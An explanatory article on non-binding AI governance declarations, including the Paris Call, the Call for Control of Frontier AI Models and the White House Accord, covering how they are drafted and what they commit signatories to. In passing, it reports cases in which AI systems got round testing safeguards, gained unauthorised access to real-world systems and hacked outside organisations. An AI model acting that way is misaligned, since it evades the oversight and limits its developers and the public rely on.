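# Non-binding declarations of principles in AI governance

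## What is a non-binding declaration of principles?

A non-binding declaration of principles is a text in which governments, companies or individuals state how they or others ought to act, without creating a duty that a court could enforce. Such declarations are a form of soft law. Soft law is the most common tool of AI governance, the rules and institutions that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, as Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University wrote in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*.

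The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a recent example. A group of governments and AI companies signed it on 9 November 2026, and the French presidency posted the text that evening (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The companies promised, among other things, to disclose the known risks of their models and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training. The Call alone does not make it illegal to break these promises. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a campaign group, immediately complained that the Call lacks enforcement power.

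The Call concerns "frontier models" but does not define the term. A model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of data to write text, produce code or carry out tasks. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time, so a rule about frontier models with no date or threshold covers a different set of systems every year. Some declarations also address recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve AI systems, including their own successors, so that each round can speed up the next. For example, a model might help its developer write training code and choose experiments, leading to a new model that is better at both jobs. The next round may then go faster or further, or it may stall if chips or slow experiments limit it. The Asilomar Principles of 2017 included a clause on RSI. The Paris Call has none, although its signatories name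 growing autonomy and loss of control among the risks they want to manage.

### The vocabulary

Soft law consists of written norms that create expectations of conduct but no legally enforceable duty. A binding rule, by contrast, is a duty in a treaty, statute or regulation whose breach has legal consequences. Declarations are only one kind of soft law. Gutierrez and Marchant's project found 634 soft-law programmes on AI published between 2001 and 2019. *Soft law 2.0*, which describes the same database, classifies 344 as recommendations or strategies, 158 as sets of principles and 60 as technical standards. The other 72 include professional codes and a dozen voluntary moratoria or bans. Only about 30% of the programmes mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation. The count ends in 2019, before most texts on frontier models were published, so it shows the variety of soft law better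 than its current volume.

A declaration is a non-binding text in which its adopters state shared principles or intentions. Drafters also use the titles charter, call and accord. "Charter" suggests permanence and a founding role, and a "call" is usually for action by others, but the title alone has no legal effect (the Charter of the United Nations is a treaty). "Declaration" can cover non-binding texts with any of these titles. Whoever signs such a text or later endorses it is a signatory.

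A recommendation is a text that an international organisation adopts and addresses to its members. Examples include the 2019 OECD Principles and the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency. According to K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), the UNESCO text applies to all 194 member states. UNESCO follows up by writing reports called "readiness assessments" with a country's own technology bodies, but there is no built-in penalty for a state that ignores the advice.

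A voluntary commitment is more specific than a principle. It is a promise by a company or state to do a particular thing, made without legal obligation. "AI should be transparent" is a principle, while "We will disclose our model's known limitations" is a commitment because it specifies who will do what. Many declarations contain both. In the Paris Call, for example, the signatories affirm a general principle of responsibility for everyone in the AI ecosystem, and the developers among them commit to particular disclosures.

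### How a lawyer tells a treaty from a declaration

As Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Concept of Legalization*, a conference declaration could have exactly the same substance as a treaty and still be a very different instrument. The difference is that states making a treaty intend to bind themselves under international law.

The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies international law, is drafting guidance on how to identify that intention. The chair of its drafting committee presented the first five draft conclusions on 5 June 2026. Under these conclusions, as Fife (2026) explains in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, a lawyer first looks for an express indication in the text. A clause stating that the agreement does not bind is "normally sufficient", but the same document might contain another clause, such as one on settling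 disputes, that suggests it does. If the text gives no express indication, the lawyer weighs the other elements as a whole, including the circumstances of adoption and what the participants did afterwards, and no single element is enough. The Commission has left its detailed list of indicators for 2027.

A document's label does not determine whether it is binding. The Inner Temple Library, following British usage, describes a memorandum of understanding as an informal record of a non-binding arrangement, but in 2017 the International Court of Justice treated a memorandum between Kenya and Somalia as a binding treaty.

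Wording is therefore evidence, and governments take trouble over it. Jeremy Hill, a treaty lawyer who advises the British foreign ministry, set treaty language beside its non-binding equivalents for a workshop in Vienna. Hill (2024), in *’Good’ or ‘bad’ practices on the types of provisions*, includes these pairs:

| In a treaty | In a non-binding text |
|---|---|
| shall | will |
| agree | decide |
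| parties | participants |
| obligations | commitments |
| article | paragraph |
| enter into force | come into effect |
| authentic (of language versions) | equally valid |

"Shall" imposes a duty, while "will" states an intention. "Should", the usual verb in recommendations, is weaker than both because it only advises. In this vocabulary, "commitment" marks a softer text than "obligation", although it sounds at least as solemn to an ordinary reader.

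A lawyer can often learn more about whether a text is binding from its closing clauses than from its verbs. After signing a treaty, a state commonly has to ratify it, that is, confirm its consent, which in many countries requires parliament's approval. The treaty then enters into force on a set date or after a set number of ratifications, and the parties register it with the United Nations. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations provides for all these steps and also contains flat commands, such as the rule that a mission's archives "shall be inviolable at any time". The states that adopted the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on European security, denied it the status of a treaty by specifying that it could not be registered with the UN.

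The Paris Call is easy to classify as non-binding under this test, even though the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) never declares itself non-binding. The text does not use "shall" or provide for ratification, entry into force or dispute settlement, and the Dutch government filed it as a "diplomatic statement". It also has no single settled text, whereas treaty negotiators would have had to decide which version was authentic. The Dutch copy lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, and notes that the statement remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch version includes "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version omits it.

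When a text does not state whether it is binding, its status can still be disputed in closer cases. In 2000, Abbott and colleagues wrote that lawyers assume significant agreements between states are binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. Fife reports that some members of the Commission rejected that inference in 2026 and held that a missing disclaimer proves nothing. Drafters who want to avoid the dispute include a disclaimer. A British memorandum with Rwanda, which Hill uses as a model, includes the sentence "This Arrangement will not be binding in International law."

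All of this applies to states and international organisations. The Commission left private entities out of its project, and Johnson and Bowman (2021) observe in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions* that treaties bind only the states that join them. Signing the Paris Call could not make a company party to a treaty, whatever verbs the drafters had chosen. Binding rules for AI developers ordinarily come from statutes and regulations.

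### Obligation, precision and delegation

Whether a text binds is only one of the things worth knowing about it. Abbott and colleagues measure legal texts on three scales, each a matter of degree:

- **Obligation** is the extent to which a rule legally binds its subjects. At the top stands an unconditional duty. Below it come duties with escape clauses, then mere exhortation, and at the bottom an explicit denial of any intent to be bound.
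- **Precision** is how clearly the text defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. At the low end nobody can determine whether a given act complies.
- **Delegation** is the authority that third parties have to interpret and apply the rules, from courts whose decisions bind down to plain political bargaining.

The scales can vary independently, and older agreements show how far apart they can lie. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons binds its parties, yet on disarmament its Article VI requires only that they "pursue negotiations in good faith". Agenda 21, the environmental programme that states adopted at Rio in 1992, binds nobody and is nonetheless dense with detail. Four AI texts spread out in much the same way:

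| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | High | High in its prohibitions | High |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | High for states that ratify | Low | Low |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI (2023) | Low | High | Low |
| Paris Call (2026) | Low | Low to moderate | Low |

The AI Act is hard law, enforced by regulators and courts. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* highlights for employers the Act's restriction on emotion-recognition systems at work. A firm considering buying cameras that read its staff's moods can check beforehand whether the Act allows them.

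The Council of Europe's convention is a treaty, but a deliberately vague one. According to Johnson and Bowman, framework conventions are broad so that many states will join and add detail later. Parties to this one "shall" adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity during the life of AI systems, but each state largely decides which measures to use. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 has requirements specific enough for an auditor to check, but no law obliges a company to follow it unless a legislature or regulator writes it into a rule. Its requirements also use the word "shall", so that word alone doesn't show whether a text is legally binding.

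The clauses of the Paris Call vary in precision. The promise of shutdown mechanisms is fairly definite. It covers model operations within the developer's control, including training and internal use, though it has no deadline. The promise on independent evaluation, meaning tests by people who do not work for the developer or depend on its approval, is much looser. Developers will support such tests "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", so a developer that admitted no outside tester could argue that it had kept this promise. The commitment to strict compliance with rigorous safety standards sounds the firmest, but it covers only standards that national authorities have established or recognised, so it requires nothing where no authority has done so.

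"Soft" and "vague" are different complaints with different remedies. The signatories of the Paris Call could make it precise by deleting every "appropriate" and adding dates, but it would still bind nobody. If states copied the present wording into a treaty, it would be binding, but few of them could be shown to have breached it. Giving an outside body the power to judge compliance would be a third change. CeSIA's phrase about teeth could refer to any of these three changes.

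A more precise rule is not always more restrictive, either. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour. A sign reading "drive slowly" may slow them down, but a limit of 55 will not. The scales also describe only a text's form. The scholars deliberately left compliance out of their definitions, because otherwise nobody could use the scales to investigate whether harder law increases compliance.

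### Who issues them

AI declarations also differ by author, and the author largely determines who can carry them out. Authorship varies by region. In the database behind *Soft law 2.0*, governments acting alone wrote about 51% of the European programmes and companies alone barely 1%, while in the United States the shares were 24% and 23%. Governments, companies and non-profit groups working together produced half of the programmes classed as international.

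On 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, 58 countries signed a statement calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI. The signatories included China, France and India but not the United States or the United Kingdom, as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported. (This statement is separate from the Paris Call of the following year.) Signing would have placed no legal obligation on the United Kingdom, but its government objected, in part, that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*.

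Companies can sign a declaration with a government. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI firms signed the White House Accord, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as a voluntary text on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is a declaration by a mixed group, so it has to divide its promises by role. Policy makers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and developers promise disclosure and shutdown mechanisms. The Call sets out no separate duties for the four civil society groups on the Canadian list, which include Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero.

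**Private experts and campaigners.** Organisers launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's session, according to HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025). More than 300 prominent figures support it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, according to the campaign's own page, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Hardly any of them could impose such limits themselves, so by signing they make a demand of governments and promise little about their own conduct.

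## How are these declarations drafted?

UNESCO's member states took two years to produce their 2021 Recommendation. Two Nordic leaders thought of an appeal on frontier models in September 2026 and published it with 22 signatures about a week later. Much of the difference in time depends on how many people may object to a draft, and how often. Diplomats say that a person or office "holds the pen" when it writes the draft and decides which proposed changes go into the next version. The penholder has real influence but still has to satisfy everyone whose name is needed on the text.

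### From expert group to vote: the OECD and UNESCO

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, began work on its AI principles in May 2018, when its committee on digital policy decided to convene an expert group. The group had more than fifty members from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities. It met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 and passed its proposals to the committee, where government delegates agreed on a draft in March. Ministers adopted it as a Recommendation at the OECD Council on 22 May 2019. Six non-member countries, including Argentina and Brazil, also adopted it.

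The experts could argue for a principle but could not insist on it. Under Article 6 of the OECD's founding convention, the organisation makes recommendations by mutual agreement of all its members, so any government can block one. The article also lets a government with a mild objection abstain, in which case the recommendation applies only to the other members. Delegates usually try to meet objections earlier, in committee, by changing the wording.

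The OECD can also revise what it has adopted. Its Council changed the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and updated the principles themselves in May 2024, after chatbots and image generators had come into wide use. One addition is that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. The drafters qualified this with "as appropriate".

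UNESCO's process had more stages between the experts' draft and the vote. Its General Conference, where every member state has a seat, commissioned a text in November 2019. The Director-General appointed 24 experts in March 2020, and they had a first draft by May. The public and participants in regional meetings commented on it over the summer, the experts revised it, and UNESCO sent the result to governments in September. Government specialists then negotiated the draft in two rounds of online meetings, in April and June 2021, and the General Conference adopted the Recommendation that November.

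UNESCO's constitution requires a two-thirds majority for a convention but only a simple majority for a recommendation. The members still negotiated for consensus, even though no single member could have blocked the text. They had reason to, since a government that has just lost a vote is unlikely to follow advice it is free to ignore. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, had no vote because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not return until 2023.

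### A summit host's draft: New Delhi

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the fourth in a series of intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. These summits have no standing committee or voting rule. The host government normally writes the declaration, sends drafts to other governments and collects endorsements. No state has a formal veto, since each decides only whether to give its own endorsement. But a host that wants many endorsements has to take an objection from an important state almost as seriously as a veto.

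The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a late draft from this process. The Council's secretariat sent it on 10 February to the national delegations in its working party on telecommunications, with a marking that restricted further distribution. The cover note describes the draft as "revised", so at least one version came before it. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the adopted text, which gives 19 February as the date of the gathering. The two differ in these places:

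| Part of the text | Revised draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | "participants from (number) countries* and international organizations" | "participants from countries and international organizations" |
| Preamble | "centered around" | "centred around" |
| Preamble | "In complimentarily with" | "In complementarity with" |
| Preamble | "we will work to fostering" | "we will work to foster" |
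| Science | "participating institutions in order to" | "participating institutions, in order to" |
| List of endorsers | "Endorsing countries", then the placeholders A, B and C | "Endorsing countries/international organizations", then 92 names |

The rest of the text is identical. Negotiators had therefore settled the substance in earlier rounds, at least nine days before the date on the declaration, and only had to proofread it and collect names. Even the one deletion looks practical. Removing the number of countries left the clumsy phrase "participants from countries", but it let India add late endorsers without changing the text.

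The 92 endorsers are 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor regions. They include all 27 EU member states, so the delegations that received the draft on 10 February represented a large block of the eventual endorsers. China, Russia, Iran and Israel endorsed the declaration, as did the United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement a year earlier.

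With so many governments endorsing it, the text contains very little that any of them could dislike. It does not use the words "risk" or "safety". The section on secure AI refers instead to "potential security aspects", and the endorsers agree only that it is important to understand these better. They also promise little about their own conduct, saying that they "will work to foster shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty" and "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations".

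### A week of phone calls: the Call for Control

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models originated at a dinner during an Arctic summit of European leaders in Rovaniemi, northern Finland, on 13–14 September 2026. Norway is not an EU member, but its prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was invited, as Nilsen (2026) reported beforehand in *Støre heads to Rovaniemi for Arctic security talks*. The dinner was meant for discussing the Arctic, but Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also agreed there to lead a joint appeal on AI.

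A week of hectic phone calls followed, according to Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026). Støre and Stubb wanted as much support as they could get during the UN General Assembly's high-level week, when heads of government meet in New York. Støre spoke to UN Secretary-General António Guterres and said Guterres had welcomed the idea. On Sunday 20 September, Støre was travelling to Canada to discuss it with Prime Minister Mark Carney, and the Call came out the next day.

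A week is too short for a public consultation or rounds of written comments. It also limits the effect of an objection. A leader who disliked a phrase could ask for a different one or decline to sign, but could not stop the two initiators from going ahead with the other signatories. At the OECD, they would have needed every member to agree or at least abstain.

The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), fits on a page. It opens with the benefits of AI and then turns to recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The leaders write that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. They then make three requests:

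1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should develop and coordinate common standards and strengthen transparency, including shared reporting of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
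3. UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

A capability threshold is a defined level of AI ability that triggers a duty, such as stronger safeguards or a halt. Under the Call, crossing a threshold would trigger a meeting. The leaders propose no thresholds of their own.

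Twenty-two people, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, had signed by the launch. Presidents or prime ministers signed for Norway, Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates also signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission. The press release from the President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives the number of countries as 20, but some news reports counted 21.

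No company signed, although the first request is addressed to companies. Several governments with large AI industries were also missing. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as absent on 22 September. That same week, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

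Støre accepted that progress would depend heavily on China and the United States. He compared AI with nuclear technology, which led states to agree the non-proliferation treaty and set up an inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency. The institution in the third request would loosely resemble that agency, and its tasks would include "verification". Støre would not say whether the next steps should run through the UN or through regional bodies, but he pointed to the G7, the group of large industrial democracies then led by France, because any agreement there would include the United States. France issued the Paris Call seven weeks later.

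Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, defended the Call on national radio that Monday. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reports that when a presenter asked him what an appeal changes, he more or less granted the point. He answered that governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool they had, since a few companies in a few countries lead the research. At least one official has since claimed that the Call had influence. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that the Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said a UN summit in Barbados on 23 November heeded the Call. Finland was one of the countries that launched it, and the summit's main message, by her ministry's account, was that AI should be human-centric and well governed, which governments had been saying for years.

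### Closed meetings in Castel Gandolfo: the Rome Declaration

Private individuals don't need instructions from a government before they sign, so an assembly of them can write, adopt and publish a text in one sitting. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War came close to doing this between 14 and 16 July 2026. Roughly 200 delegates attended, according to Mares in *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a 'clarion call'*. More than two dozen were Nobel laureates, and the others included former heads of state, religious leaders, academics and AI researchers, some from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The co-sponsors included the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Harvard Medical School, Notre Dame and the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago.

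The delegates met for two days in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo, outside Rome. Expert panels discussed autonomous weapons, the use of AI in nuclear command and control, and the danger that a conflict could escalate at machine speed. Toni Erskine, a professor of international relations at the Australian National University, was in one of the working groups, "A New Architecture of Global Responsibility". According to ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* (2026), her group covered international law, AI regulation, multilateral institutions and possible talks between the United States, Russia and China, and she took part in discussions about the drafting.

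On the third day the assembly moved to the Senatorial Palace on Rome's Capitoline Hill, where the laureates in attendance signed the declaration. The signatories were a small part of the group that had deliberated. The researchers from AI companies could influence the text without putting their names or their employers' names to it. The organisers probably arrived with a draft, since three days is very little time for 200 people to write six principles from scratch.

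Those principles cover AI governance, nuclear disarmament and the risks of new technology. The laureates call for a treaty that bars automated systems from making the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. They want nuclear-armed states to review how well their arsenals are protected against interference by AI. They also want AI developers to publish the principles that guide their models' behaviour and to be accountable for them. One clause sets conditions on self-improving AI.

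The participants' published accounts do not describe an open quarrel over any clause. The closest they come concerns the phrase "meaningful human control", which the declaration includes. *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*, published by Pugwash, reports that participants repeatedly discussed how anyone can understand and define the phrase when AI is affecting the integrity of information. Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that works to reduce nuclear danger, helped organise the assembly. The phrase is hard to define because an officer who approves a launch in response to a false warning from an AI system has, in one sense, kept control of the decision.

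### How consensus shapes the wording

The more signatures a text needs, the closer its wording moves to what the least willing signatory will accept. The New Delhi declaration and the Call for Control can be fairly compared because 16 of the 20 countries behind the Call had also endorsed the declaration. Those 16 endorsed a text without the word "risk" in February, then asked for mandatory testing in September. This may partly be because they had become more worried in between, given the incidents the Call mentions, and because the summit in India was mainly about spreading AI's benefits. But the February text also had to be acceptable to the United States, China and some seventy others.

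Hedging is the simplest way to get a reluctant government to endorse a declaration. The New Delhi endorsers recognise the value of open-source AI "where appropriate", and the leaders behind the Call ask UN members to "explore" creating an institution, a request that a member could meet by holding a seminar. Hedges can also keep a broad principle reasonable. The OECD's principles cover every AI system from a spam filter to a frontier model, and it would make no sense to require an emergency override in all of them. "As appropriate" limits the duty to the systems that need it, but the drafters have not said which systems those are, so each developer or government decides for itself.

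The UN General Assembly confirmed in 2001 that "takes note of" and "notes" are neutral terms, expressing neither approval nor disapproval. Diplomats who want to show support write "welcomes" or "endorses". In the New Delhi declaration, the endorsers take note of something six times, including a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a network of scientific institutions and a playbook on infrastructure. In one case they take note only "of the development of" a platform. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, although the declaration would be non-binding without it. This wording let India include its summit's projects in a document with 92 endorsers without any of them having to approve of the projects.

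Drafters also draw on earlier texts, since governments seldom reopen arguments over wording they have already accepted. The UNESCO Recommendation is based on a long list of human rights instruments. The Rome laureates, who had no governments to satisfy, quoted earlier texts for their authority instead. They took "remember your humanity, and forget the rest" from Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's 1955 manifesto against nuclear weapons, and "unarmed and disarming peace" from Pope Leo XIV. Vague references can be useful too. The Call welcomes "the recently launched initiatives" on AI risk without naming any, so each signatory can have a different initiative in mind.

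That last example is ambiguous, meaning it can be read as two different demands, whereas a hedge weakens a single demand. The first request in the Call is for companies to develop safety protocols "including mandatory pre-deployment testing". This could mean testing required by law, in which case the leaders are asking for legislation, which is their own job. It could also mean testing required by a company's own protocol, which the company can change. A government that wants a licensing regime and one that wants self-regulation could therefore both sign.

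Diplomats who approve of vague wording call it constructive ambiguity, and there are serious arguments for it. Without it, governments may not agree on any text, and even a vague text puts a subject on the agenda and shows which governments care about it. Countries with different legal systems also need room to reach the same end by different means. Precise wording can also become outdated quickly in a fast-moving field. The OECD's 2019 definition of AI covered systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and make predictions, recommendations or decisions. In 2023 the OECD Council dropped "human-defined" and added "content" to the list of outputs, because the old wording fitted generative AI poorly. UNESCO's drafters had declined to give a single definition of AI, reasoning that it would have to change with the technology.

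Critics can reply that agreeing on words is worth little if the parties disagree about what the words require. The classic example is Security Council Resolution 242, adopted unanimously after the 1967 war. The English text provides for Israel's withdrawal "from territories", while the French text has "des territoires", which can mean "from the territories". A clearer text would probably not have passed unanimously, and governments have argued about the missing article in the English ever since.

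The Call for Control was interpreted in conflicting ways on its first day. In the English text, the proposed institution would "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", which suggests a meeting of governments about a dangerous model. In the summary that Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen took from the Norwegian news agency NTB, the institution would summon the states that cross the limits, which sounds more like a hearing for offenders. Prime Minister Støre told NTB that companies must be able to stop a dangerous development and give warning of it. The text does not ask companies to be able to stop anything, so his description would lead readers to think the signatories had asked for more than they had.

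"Meaningful human control" is a harder case because the laureates were calling for a treaty. A declaration can leave the phrase undefined and still make clear to governments that machines should not launch nuclear weapons. Treaty negotiators would have to decide whether an officer with two minutes and a screen full of AI-generated warnings has meaningful control, and they would find little help in the Rome text.

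Ambiguous wording does the least harm when someone is responsible for revisiting it. The OECD could fix its definition in 2023 because the committee behind it still met. The leaders who signed the Call neither assigned a body to explore a new institution nor set a date for doing so, and the New Delhi endorsers ended by saying that they "look forward to continued cooperation".

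## What does signing or adopting one commit anyone to?

Signing or adopting a declaration creates no legal duty to carry it out, but it does create a public record that a government or company accepted the text, which critics can later hold against it. The strength of that record depends on how the text was accepted. A leader who signs has clearly accepted it. A delegate who stays silent while the chair announces a consensus may have accepted it grudgingly, and a minister who praises its aims without signing hasn't accepted any specific commitment.

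### Consensus, signature, endorsement and sympathy

In diplomacy, consensus normally means that nobody formally objects, even if some states disagree with parts of the text. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI this way in March 2024. The United States had proposed it, more than 120 states co-sponsored it, and none of the 193 members asked for a vote, so all of them count as having accepted it. A government with doubts can let a text pass and then read out an "explanation of position" that records which paragraphs it dislikes. Readers need these statements as well as the resolution to know what each state really agreed to.

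Adopting a declaration by consensus fixes its wording but has little other legal effect. Some organisations attach a procedural duty to adoption. UNESCO's constitution, for example, requires each member state to submit a new recommendation to its competent authorities, often its parliament, within a year of the session that adopted it. This duty is binding, although the recommendation is not, and it applies even to members that opposed the text. A government can meet it by sending the document to parliament, without taking any further action.

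A state that signs a treaty must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, even before ratification, until it makes clear that it will not join. Signing a declaration creates no such duty. A state can still bind itself by words alone. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had taken on a legal duty to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because its president and ministers had publicly said that it would. The court based its decision on France's intention to bind itself, and a leader who signs a text that everyone describes as voluntary shows no such intention.

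Companies are outside this part of international law, but domestic law may still apply to their promises. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, which it has taken to include broken privacy promises. Google settled one such case in 2011, over its social network Buzz. An AI company that advertised its compliance with a declaration while ignoring it might face a similar case, and a listed company might also be misleading its investors. The promise would have to be fairly specific, because a court can establish whether a company hired an auditor by a certain date but would struggle to decide whether its controls were "robust".

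Later endorsers normally make the same promises as the first signatories without having had any say over the wording, as the six non-members did when they adopted the OECD's AI principles. Endorsing can be as simple as writing to the organisers, so someone has to keep the list of endorsers accurate.

Some people agree with the spirit of a text without signing it. In April 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed with parts of an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but he thought it lacked technical nuance and did not sign. Nobody can break a commitment of this kind, because the speaker never specifies which clauses he accepts. Its main use is political, since organisers learn whom to approach next time and critics get a statement to quote.

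Signatories can also use one declaration to praise another. France did not sign the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September 2026, as Le Monde Informatique reported in *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later its president signed the Paris Call, which lists the Call for Control among the efforts that "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation". France thereby praised the earlier text without committing to any of its requests.

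### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The clearest case of commitment by signature is the accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation involving Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and circulated a draft before a White House lunch, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Huang and administration officials helped to shape it. The companies therefore had a large part in writing the promises they would make to the government.

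Trump posted the accord on his social network, Truth Social. It consists of one page of text and one of signatures. Its title may mislead, because "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the accord uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Trump prefers that name, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it.

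The signatories besides Trump were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX), Zuckerberg and Huang. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino describes in most detail:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developer intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or otherwise enter technical systems in unintended ways.
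2. An internal team checks that the controls are operating as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

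Banks use a similar arrangement, in which risk managers check the traders, auditors check the risk managers and the board hears from both. Such checks make it harder for one careless team to hide a failure from its own company. But the auditors check whether the controls work, and each company designs its own, so a company could pass with undemanding controls that worked as designed. In Mascellino's account, the reports also go no further than the board, with no duty to publish them or send them to the government.

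Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", a phrase with no legal meaning. The text has no penalties, and at first it had no timetable. A signatory that broke its word would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, which can matter a good deal to companies that want government contracts and permits for data centres. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also compared the accord to "a constitution". The comparison is poor, because a constitution usually gives somebody the power to restrain those it governs, and Trump was praising the companies for "tremendous self-policing". He did say that he would name someone to oversee the agreement, and he suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI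 development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

According to Rugaber and colleagues, the signatories also wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Basu quotes this as "laws or regulations"). That makes it a little awkward for a signatory to argue that such a law would be wrong in principle, but a company could lobby against every bill in Congress without breaking the accord. The signatories committed themselves to the four layers whether or not any law follows. Earlier the same day, Trump had promised that the government would not limit AI's development.

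People who signed or welcomed the accord interpreted it differently. Amodei called it only "a start" and told reporters that the mechanism for addressing AI's "very real risks" was "still under discussion". Zuckerberg also told reporters that it was "a start", though neither man had to specify the next step. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

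Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, defended the accord, arguing that it balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after AI systems had hacked outside organisations, and he expects the consequences of such incidents to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on internet policy, argued that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

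Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before, which makes the accord a weaker source of new safety work. It may still be useful because six rivals have now accepted the same list, which outsiders can use to compare them.

The list became easier to check in December. The companies met the administration's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs, and agreed to dates. The White House published them on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

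| Deadline | What each company has agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
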